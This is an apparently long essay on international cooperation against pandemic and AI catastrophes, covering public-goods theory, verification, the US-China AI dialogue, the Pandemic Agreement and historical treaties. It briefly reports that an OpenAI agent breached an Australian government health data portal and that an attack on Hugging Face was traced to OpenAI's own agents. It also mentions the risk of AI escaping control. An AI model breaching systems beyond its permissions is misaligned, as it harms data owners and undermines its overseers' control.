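If q is 10%, a society that learns after one disaster has a 90% chance of getting the opportunity to learn, while one that needs ten disasters has only a 35% chance. If a hazard's first disaster is likely to be its largest, q is high from the start, and even a society that learns quickly may not get that opportunity.

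People can learn the same lesson from smaller incidents, with less harm, but they often ignore them. Leigh points out that SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika were all warnings of a pandemic. In early 2020 many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and tests. Chicago had a much clearer warning in the fire of 1871, but three years later most of the buildings in the path of the second fire still burned easily.

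Some defences were developed before the harm they guard against occurred. Researchers invented public-key encryption before online shopping existed, so it was available when people needed it. Astronomers began searching systematically for dangerous asteroids although none had destroyed a city in recorded history. Both efforts were cheap compared with rebuilding a city, and neither required millions of people to change their behaviour. Physical evidence of past impacts also supported the case for the asteroid search. Defences against pandemics can also be cheap if they pay for themselves in ordinary years, for instance by preventing common infections.

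Nielsen concludes from the usual pattern that ideas that seem unrealistic today may become acceptable after a serious AI disaster, so he wants people to develop them now. This would shorten the delay in responding, but only if people survive the disaster.

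## What would lead rival states to cooperate?

London could build its sewers without asking any other government, and they protected Londoners even when travellers brought cholera back. A country can also install air filters and patch its computers on its own. But it can't detect an outbreak that begins abroad in a place with no laboratories, or make a foreign company keep its AI agents under control.

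Closing the border gains little time against a pathogen that spreads exponentially. If infections double every three days, keeping out 90% of infected travellers delays an outbreak by about ten days, the time infections take to grow tenfold. Keeping out 99% delays it by about twenty days. Software crosses borders even more easily. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US government's international broadcaster VOA, mentions that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal.

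### Three kinds of global public good

The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how the efforts of different countries combine, and three of his types matter here:

- Weakest link: the country that does least sets the level of protection for everyone.
- Single best effort: one country's success is enough for all.
- Sum of efforts: every country's contribution adds to the total.

Suppose nine countries each make an effort of 90 and a tenth country makes an effort of 10. A weakest-link good then has a level of 10, a single-best-effort good has a level of 90, and a sum-of-efforts good has a level of 820. Ten more units of effort would double the weakest-link good, but only if they were made in the tenth country. Rich countries can therefore have a selfish reason to pay for protection in poor ones.

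Pandemic detection is mostly a weakest-link good, meaning that the world's protection depends on the country with the weakest surveillance. If infections double about every three days and a pathogen spreads unnoticed there for two extra weeks, the world faces about 25 times as many infections. Surveillance elsewhere also matters, because sequencing at a foreign airport may still catch the pathogen later.

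Inventing a vaccine depends on the single best effort, since one working design can serve everyone. Several countries could afford to develop a vaccine alone, so the main difficulty is sharing it, because the country that invents it may give its own citizens the first doses. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO), Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, complained that during Covid too many countries waited for vaccines while others got far more than they needed, according to Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026).

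Restraint in AI training is harder to classify. If five developers each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe in a year, the total risk is 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one of them stops. In this case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, and each country is tempted to leave restraint to the others. Suppose a country loses 3 units of benefit by holding back, while each of ten countries, including itself, gains 1. A country that acts alone loses 2 units overall, although each would gain 7 if all ten acted.

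But if one developer runs a 20% risk and the other four run 2% each, the total risk is about 26%, and it would still be 20% if those four stopped entirely. Restraint then works much more like a weakest-link good, and an agreement that leaves out the most reckless developer achieves little. Barrett, however, puts mutual restraint in a separate category.

### The security dilemma

States can fail to cooperate even when all of them only want to be safe. If one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours can't be sure what the weapons are for, so they arm as well, and everyone may end up less safe than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. This gives four cases:

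| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell defence from offence | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states arm heavily and may strike first | States alarm one another, but each can often become safe without endangering the rest |
| Others can tell defence from offence | Attack remains tempting, but peaceful states can show their intentions and preparations for attack give warning | The safest case: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

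Air filters and respirators don't threaten anyone, so a country can stockpile them without frightening its neighbours. Vaccine research is more ambiguous. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) point out that vaccine designers have to work with dangerous pathogens and sometimes develop them. They expect that defences against AI will likewise require advanced AI. An outsider who sees a laboratory working with dangerous pathogens, or an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws, has to guess what its owner intends.

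The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in November 2026 that American laboratories must keep their lead in AI because it is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese leaders can't easily tell whether the lead is kept for defence or for attack, so they have a reason to try to close the gap, which would make Americans feel less safe.

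Terrorists and runaway AI systems threaten rival states alike, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Before the US and China began their dialogue on AI, Bessent said one purpose would be "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. The two governments' interests largely coincide on this point.

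### How defence can make a treaty acceptable

Defence can also change whether an agreement is worth the risk. Suppose a treaty is worth 5 to a country, but there is a 10% chance that a rival will cheat, which would cost the country 100. The expected loss is 10, so the country refuses. If better defences cut the cost of being cheated to 40, the expected loss falls to 4 and the country accepts. Where p is the chance of cheating, L the loss it would cause and B the benefit of the treaty, a country should accept if:

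p × L < B

With the defences, the country needs to be sure only that the chance of cheating is below 12.5%, rather than below 5%, so the treaty can work with weaker inspections. The rival may also be less inclined to cheat if it would gain less by doing so.

But defences can also reduce the value of the treaty. If they already prevent some of the harm the treaty was meant to prevent, B might fall from 5 to 3, and the country would refuse again. Defences therefore help most where the treaty has other benefits, such as avoiding the cost of an arms race. They can also make a well-protected country more willing to cheat or attack, as critics of missile defence often warn.

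A treaty is much harder to justify when the threat could destroy a society. If cheating would do 10,000 units of harm and the treaty's benefit is still 5, the chance of cheating would have to be below 0.05% for the treaty to be worthwhile, and no inspector could guarantee that.

### Checking that others keep their promises

Verification means checking whether the other parties are keeping an agreement. It is easiest for things that are large, rare and slow to build, like missile silos, which satellites can photograph. Verification is harder for AI models because they are files that people can copy in minutes and store almost anywhere.

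Training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could find the data centres. But the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. To tell the difference, inspectors might have to examine code and data that companies and governments want to keep secret. Because the hardware is expensive and difficult to replace, one alternative is to build limits on misuse into it. Zelikow and colleagues considered this promising enough to study but said in 2024 that the work was at a very early stage. Even perfect checks on training wouldn't reveal what people did with a finished model, which takes far less hardware to run.

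Laboratories are harder still to monitor, because vaccine makers and weapon makers use much of the same equipment, and a small team can destroy its cultures before inspectors arrive. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 laboratories, one of which is hiding a weapons programme. If an inspection exposes a guilty laboratory 95% of the time and wrongly flags an innocent one 5% of the time, inspectors will probably flag the guilty laboratory, along with about 50 innocent ones. They would need further access to clear the innocent ones, and companies would worry about losing trade secrets.

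Inspectors also need time to find violations. If each visit has a 20% chance of finding a violation, ten visits will find it 89% of the time, but a violation that ends before the second visit has an 80% chance of going undetected. This is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons, since a small group can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model quickly and cheaply.

Encrypted screening of DNA orders suggests a way to reduce the conflict between checking and secrecy. But customers must submit an order to get DNA, whereas a cheating government would try to keep its forbidden work out of the system.

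### Who should take part?

The historian Michael Bess proposes that countries gradually build a system of global cooperation and collective security over the next century, eventually including all of them, with a much stronger United Nations. He thinks small, deliberate reforms can build on one another. In 1950, for example, Western Europe had just come through the latest in centuries of wars, and four decades later its governments were forming a partial union that made war between them almost unthinkable.

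Europe's example shows that deep rivalries can end, though the countries involved also had American protection and a common adversary in the Soviet Union. The greater difficulty is how long the larger transformation could take. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of one within the century Bess allows is about 63%. He accepts that the transformation may never happen, and he also recommends interim measures to make the world safer.

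Zelikow and colleagues would start with allies that are "ready, willing, and able". The allied governments would test the most advanced AI themselves for hostile uses and loss of control, and develop countermeasures together. Companies would at first follow voluntary guidance. Courts could consult this guidance when deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care, and standards bodies could later turn it into formal technical rules.

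Part of the coalition the plan proposes already existed when it was written. The British and American AI safety institutes were testing models together, and in 2024 ten countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to form a network of such institutes. Allies can share secrets more easily than rivals, but a coalition of allies doesn't restrain the countries outside it. The plan has wider circles for suppliers and other countries, but its stated aim of securing "democratic advantage" gives China a reason to see the whole project as hostile.

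Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and one of the paper's four authors, also helped design a scheme that doesn't depend on trust. In 2025 he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. If one state came close to a decisive lead, its rivals would disrupt its AI project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. The three authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and combine it with controls to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

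Sabotage would have to be fairly reliable to deter anyone. Suppose a state would gain 100 from dominance and lose 50 if its rivals wrecked the project. Pursuing dominance is worthwhile unless the rivals would succeed more than two times in three. They would also have to notice the project in time and distinguish it from ordinary research. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, but a state considering sabotage would have to act on an estimate of what its rival was about to achieve, and a mistake could start a war.

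Even if states deter their rivals, a state could still lose control of its own AI. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Buterin prefers agreements that bind all sides equally. In *d/acc*, he describes AI chips that would stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly authorization. Each authorization would apply to every such chip in the world or to none, so no country could switch off only its rivals' chips. This removes one reason for a weaker country to refuse. But a freeze would preserve the leader's advantage, and governments would still have to check that nobody was making chips without this control.

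### What the United States and China have agreed

In 2024 Chinese President Xi Jinping and then US President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24 reports that little cooperation on AI followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments.

China and the United States held the first round of their dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of Xi's state visit that month, the two countries announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, according to *Urgent* (2026), an announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The White House calls it the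 "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful even between rivals, because each country is safer if the other's companies catch dangerous behaviour early. But a government may hesitate to share a test that reveals how far its models have advanced.

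Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up the incident channel, both governments would first have to make their main AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The attack on Hugging Face shows why company reporting matters, since the American government could not have used OpenAI's reports to warn anyone until the company had traced the attack to its own agents.

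The United States has so far relied partly on voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six American technology companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, and it doesn't apply to Chinese companies, so it doesn't replace the reporting rules that Triolo describes.

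Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not start major military operations on its own. The evidence for this agreement is thin, since VOA points out that it doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese account in which Xi speaks more generally of keeping AI under human control.

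TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They would have to define what counts as a major operation and decide how much a human must do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation takes part in the decision but may not have much control over it.

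The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Instead, the AI dialogue began within the trade talks, which makes it easier for either side to use safety as leverage.

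Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit may have achieved close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. He still thinks talks can help each government understand the risks. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

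### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

Cooperation against pandemics has produced a more detailed text, but it isn't yet in force. WHO's member states adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. To reach a deal, they left out the most contentious part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Countries can't sign the agreement until this annex is finished.

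The annex would in effect exchange a weakest-link good for the products of the best laboratories. Countries where outbreaks begin would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to about 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) explains that WHO would then distribute these by risk and need, paying particular attention to developing countries.

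Manufacturers would donate at least half of that 20% and sell the rest at affordable prices. If they made 500 million doses of a vaccine a month, WHO would receive 100 million. At that rate it would take WHO 40 months to supply four billion people with one dose each, so in a fast pandemic poorer countries would still have to buy or make most of what they needed. But even this promise gives them a reason to report an outbreak promptly, when they might otherwise fear losing trade and tourism and getting no vaccine in return.

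The negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. They ended another two-week round on 13 November without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Ramakrishnan's *WHO* (2026), a report for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, lists questions that were still open after the September round. They included what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases should take part.

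Some delegations told the Third World Network that, given the stakes, there was no reason to rush. Tedros disagreed, telling delegates in November, "The deadline is the next pandemic, which could arrive at any time." Both positions are understandable. A badly written annex could discourage countries from sharing samples, but each year of delay is another year in which a pandemic would force the world to improvise as it did with Covid.

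The United States may stay outside the agreement. It says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a partisan Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. American companies developed some of the first Covid vaccines, so their absence would weaken the exchange. They might still be able to join through contracts with WHO, but negotiators have yet to settle which manufacturers the system will include.

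## What do past attempts at cooperation show?

The Pandemic Agreement and the American-Chinese dialogue on AI are too new to judge, but several older attempts to control a shared danger have had decades to succeed or fail. Governments eradicated smallpox and set the ozone layer on course to recover. They failed to put atomic energy under international control in 1946, and their later efforts to limit nuclear and biological weapons had mixed results.

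### The Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators, spray cans and foams once commonly contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases rise high into the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs do the same damage wherever people release them, according to the OECD, so no country can protect the ozone layer alone.

When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. The treaty first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, a target they later replaced with a complete phase-out by 1996. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, attributes much of this speed to an unusual voting rule. Two-thirds of the members, including a majority of both rich and poor countries,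 can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. Six months after formal notice, the new limit binds every member, even those that voted against it.

The chemical industry had its own reasons to accept a treaty. The United States already restricted some uses of CFCs, and American companies expected stricter rules. They wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules, so DuPont, a major producer, joined the call for international limits. Companies developing substitutes also stood to sell more of them. The American government had little reason to leave the effort to others. Its environmental agency estimated that compliance would cost about $21 billion and that the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth more than $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone.

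Other countries needed more persuasion. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty so that producers could not escape the limits by moving there (Centre for Public Impact, *The Montreal Protocol*). Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and had more urgent ones. Only 21 had ratified the treaty by January 1991, when a fund to help them opened its secretariat (Multilateral Fund, 2005). Rich countries provided $160 million for the first three years and offered another $80 million if more poor countries joined. By the end of 2019, the fund had received $4.07 billion (Environmental Investigation Agency, *Saving the Planet by Degrees*, 2021), which is only about $140 million a year. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

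Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reports. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade, but scientists attribute this partly to unusual weather. They estimate it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the atmosphere still contained as much of these chemicals as in 2000, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

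The Montreal Protocol has also survived a serious case of cheating. Emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, began rising unexpectedly in 2013, and two air-sampling networks detected the change. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to study the region responsible for much of the rise. Emissions then fell again. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* calls this the first known substantive violation. The violation took about five years to come to light even though the gas drifted to instruments in other countries, and a secret laboratory or a copied AI model might never leave such a trace.

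The Montreal Protocol still needs maintenance. Many companies replaced CFCs with gases that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, so in 2016 members agreed in Kigali to reduce those too. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified that amendment, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. That month members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that the fund needed $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). Members also failed to agree on how to run new air-monitoring stations, even though their reported emissions of one powerful greenhouse gas still don't match scientists' measurements.

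### Smallpox

Smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people in 1967 and killed about 2 million. In the late 1950s, a Soviet scientist, Viktor Zhdanov, had persuaded WHO's members to attempt eradication, but the campaign made slow progress until they expanded it in 1967 under an American, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States provided money and staff. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

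If each patient infects five others on average, an epidemic shrinks once more than 80% of people are immune (1 − 1/5). In a country of 100 million, that means over 80 million successful vaccinations. Health workers reduced the number needed by finding patients, isolating them and vaccinating the people around them. They still had to prevent more than four in every five infections, but only around known cases. With 1,000 patients who each had 100 contacts, 100,000 vaccinations might be enough.

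The campaign against smallpox cost about $300 million from 1967, or about $150 for every person the disease killed in that year alone. The affected countries paid roughly two-thirds of the total. Rich countries also saved money because they could stop vaccinating their own people.

Biology made smallpox unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, its rash made patients easy to identify, and the vaccine tolerated heat and gave lasting protection. An engineered pathogen might offer none of these advantages. Cooperation was also politically easier than in arms control, because neither superpower had to give up a weapon or open a military base, and each could test the other's vaccine for itself.

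### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials wanted an agreement before an arms race began. A group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer doubted that inspectors alone could catch cheats. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's bomb materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. It would spread its plants across several countries, so no country would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

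President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He wanted violators to be punished swiftly, with no veto in the Security Council. He also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans gave up anything comparable. The Soviet government proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first destroy all atomic weapons within three months. They would also keep the veto and punish their own violators. Ten countries voted for Baruch's plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended it.

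The order of steps was a problem because either side could stop halfway. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrets of its scientific progress and of its uranium supply, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for several other reasons even with a fairer order. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep theirs to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and expected their monopoly to last many years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world's stock of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

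The episode still gives some grounds for hope. After Hiroshima, influential people in the only nuclear-armed state seriously considered giving up its monopoly, an idea that would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. Some of the plan's ideas about inspections also survived. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the first bombs, counts modern nuclear safeguards as part of the plan's legacy.

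### Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons

Governments later settled for the more modest aim of keeping the number of nuclear states small. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries could keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those members could obtain peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. This unequal bargain may have been easier to agree on than the Baruch Plan because it let the strongest countries keep their weapons. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) argues that arms control generally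 doesn't happen when it limits the power of powerful countries.

Six countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1970, including Israel, which historians believe had them by then. Four more, including South Africa, acquired them in the next 56 years. The pace fell from about one country every four years to one every fourteen.

The treaty's inspectors have a practical advantage, because they can count the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that bombs need. Knowledge of how to build a bomb is much easier to get than these materials. Nielsen recounts that the weapons designer Ted Taylor said there was a way to make a bomb that was so simple he didn't want to describe it. After his remarks appeared in a book, at least two people worked out plausible designs, but they didn't have the material to build a bomb.

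We can't credit the treaty with the whole difference between Kennedy's figure and the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today. Kennedy meant his figure as a warning, and many countries able to build a bomb never decided to. Others had American protection or gave up under American pressure. The treaty may even have encouraged some weapons programmes through the sharing of civilian technology, according to critics Trager cites. Iraq hid its weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 before testing a bomb.

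Scientists helped prepare several Cold War agreements. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the American bomb project when it became clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb, helped found the Pugwash conferences in 1957. Scientists from both sides met there in private and discussed technical problems, such as how to detect nuclear tests, without committing their governments. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

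Nielsen thinks many people are probably alive today because of treaties that Pugwash helped make possible. The scientists' influence is hard to separate from that of events, because the test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Scientists also worked out the detailed proposals behind the Baruch Plan, but the plan still failed. Such preparation probably matters most when governments already want an agreement.

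Gains from arms control can also lapse. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used, so it expired on 5 February 2026. The Montreal Protocol has no expiry date, and its members can keep updating it by vote.

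### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. Powerful countries found the ban easier to accept because some of them considered germ weapons less effective than other weapons they had. Trager explains that, for the same reason, they thought it less important to monitor compliance, and the convention has no inspectors.

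The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that used anthrax, plague and other diseases. Former Soviet scientists say the diseases included smallpox, which their government was helping to eradicate. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth, but complaints under the convention go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A defector revealed much of the programme in 1989, and Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

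Trager thinks the ban still mattered. Only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists who worked on them could not admit it to colleagues. Trager accepts that nobody can know how many countries would have built them without the convention. The lack of open claims is weak evidence, since a country that broke the ban would hide its weapons, as the Soviet Union did. But the stigma probably makes it harder to recruit scientists and train armies to use such weapons.

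Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspectors would probably miss violations and could expose commercial and defence secrets. Concerns about secrecy had also hindered the Baruch Plan.

### Which conditions helped?

Five conditions recur in these cases, though not all of them matter in every case:

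| Condition | Ozone | Smallpox | Baruch Plan | Non-proliferation | Biological weapons ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detectable violations | Mostly | Cases were easy to see | No | Mostly | No |
| Available substitutes | Yes, other chemicals | Not needed | No | Partly, protection by allies | Yes, other weapons |
| Shared loss without agreement | Yes | Yes | Leaders disagreed | Partly | Partly |
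| Enforcement | Trade limits and funding | Hardly needed | Never agreed | Sanctions, unevenly applied | Very weak |
| Result | Near-complete phase-out | Eradication | Failure | Spread slowed | Large secret breach |

The same conditions can be used to score advanced AI and dangerous biotechnology:

| Condition | Advanced AI | Dangerous biotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Partial: few companies make the best chips or train the best models, but people can copy a finished model | Partial: a few companies sell most custom DNA, but laboratories can buy machines to make their own |
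| Detectable violations | Partial: inspectors could find large data centres, but not easily tell what runs in them | Weak: a small laboratory can hide its work or pass it off as medical research |
| Available substitutes | Weak: no safer technology offers the same military and commercial advantages | Fairly strong: most medical research can do without the most dangerous experiments |
| Shared loss | Partial: everyone loses if AI escapes control, but leaders disagree about how likely that is | Strong for a contagious pathogen, which could spread back to the country that released it |
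| Enforcement | Weak: governments could withhold chips, but already do so as part of their rivalry | Weak: governments could regulate DNA suppliers, but the weapons ban has no inspectors |

On these scores, AI most resembles atomic energy in 1946. Only a few organisations are in the lead, but they have no substitute for what they would give up. Zaidi and Dafoe point to differences that make AI harder to control. Private companies do most of the work, and the risk of accidents is harder to picture than a bombed city. Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI's military value has no obvious limit. But they judge that today's great powers know more about one another than the superpowers did and have less sharply opposed interests, which favours agreement.

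Controlling biotechnology is more like the 1972 ban on biological weapons, because countries can do without the worst applications but can easily hide them. Controlling the supply of DNA looks more like protecting the ozone layer. Governments that require suppliers to screen DNA orders could agree to buy DNA and the machines that make it only from countries with the same rule, much as members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders. A supplier that refused to screen would then lose most of its market. This would not stop a government that made its own DNA, but it could make it much harder for a small group to get dangerous DNA.

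### How much can we learn from five cases?

The tables describe conditions that might help, but we can't tell from them which are necessary. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of those. Knowing which attempts succeeded can also bias the choice of conditions.

A simple success rate would be just as uncertain. Counting ozone, smallpox and non-proliferation as successes and the other two as failures gives three successes in five. If we start by treating every success rate as equally likely, that result gives a 90% range of about 27% to 85% for the true rate. Even this range assumes that the five are a random sample of attempts, which they aren't.

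Lists of past cooperation tend to leave out talks that never produced a treaty. In December 2021, after eight years of discussing weapons that choose their own targets, governments barely managed to agree on ten more days of meetings, according to Trager. The outcome of each case can also depend on a few people or events. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear negotiations are in some ways a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They therefore prefer to study how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions, rather than treat the outcome as the main lesson.

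Even the Montreal Protocol, the clearest success, depended partly on luck, because the danger grew slowly enough for people to notice it. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, pointed out that industry might have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs does. He thought this would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, and in all seasons, by the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it.

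### Did cooperation work, or was the world lucky?

People who think nuclear history shows that cooperation works can point to the small number of nuclear states and the fall in warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though nuclear states have lost wars to countries without them. Survivorship bias can't fully explain this record, because a single bomb on one city would have left plenty of people alive to report it. The superpowers also cooperated to prevent accidents. They set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, and Trager notes that the United States shared with the Soviet Union its technology for locking nuclear weapons.

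Nielsen thinks the danger has only partly receded. He writes that on at least two occasions one person chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine under pressure from American ships, reportedly refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. No treaty guaranteed that either man would make the right choice, though war might not have followed if he had chosen differently. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning, and the account of Arkhipov's role depends on witnesses' memories.

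We can't tell from the long peace how large the danger of nuclear war was. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would have been only about 1.6%, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 44%. People who got through those years could easily conclude that their precautions had worked, but their chance of avoiding a nuclear war for another 81 years would still be only 44%.

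Each view is right about part of the problem. Cooperation reduced the number of nuclear warheads and probably did much to limit how many countries have them. But the remaining weapons could still be launched because of a false alarm or a leader's bad decision, and according to Nielsen they could destroy every city with more than 100,000 people.

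## Could building defences make matters worse?

Each superpower avoided nuclear war partly because it expected the other to retaliate. A shield that stopped the retaliation would have weakened that restraint, even if the country that built it only wanted to protect its people. Defences can backfire in other ways too. Dangerous material can escape from the laboratories that study it, people who feel safe may take more risks, and governments may delay restrictions because somebody has promised a defence. Many defences also depend on monitoring, which gives power to whoever does the monitoring.

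### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

In 1967 American leaders proposed that both superpowers limit their defences against missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that such defences save lives. His government later accepted limits, and in May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they cut this to one.

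The worry was that a missile shield too weak to stop a full attack could still stop a retaliation weakened by a first strike. Suppose a country has 400 interceptors, each with a 90% chance of destroying one warhead, and its rival has 2,000 warheads. If the rival launches them all, about 1,640 get through. But if the country strikes first and destroys 80% of them, the rival can retaliate with only 400, and about 40 get through. The shield is therefore far more useful to a country that starts the war. With only 100 interceptors, about 310 of those 400 would get through, which should be enough to deter a first strike.

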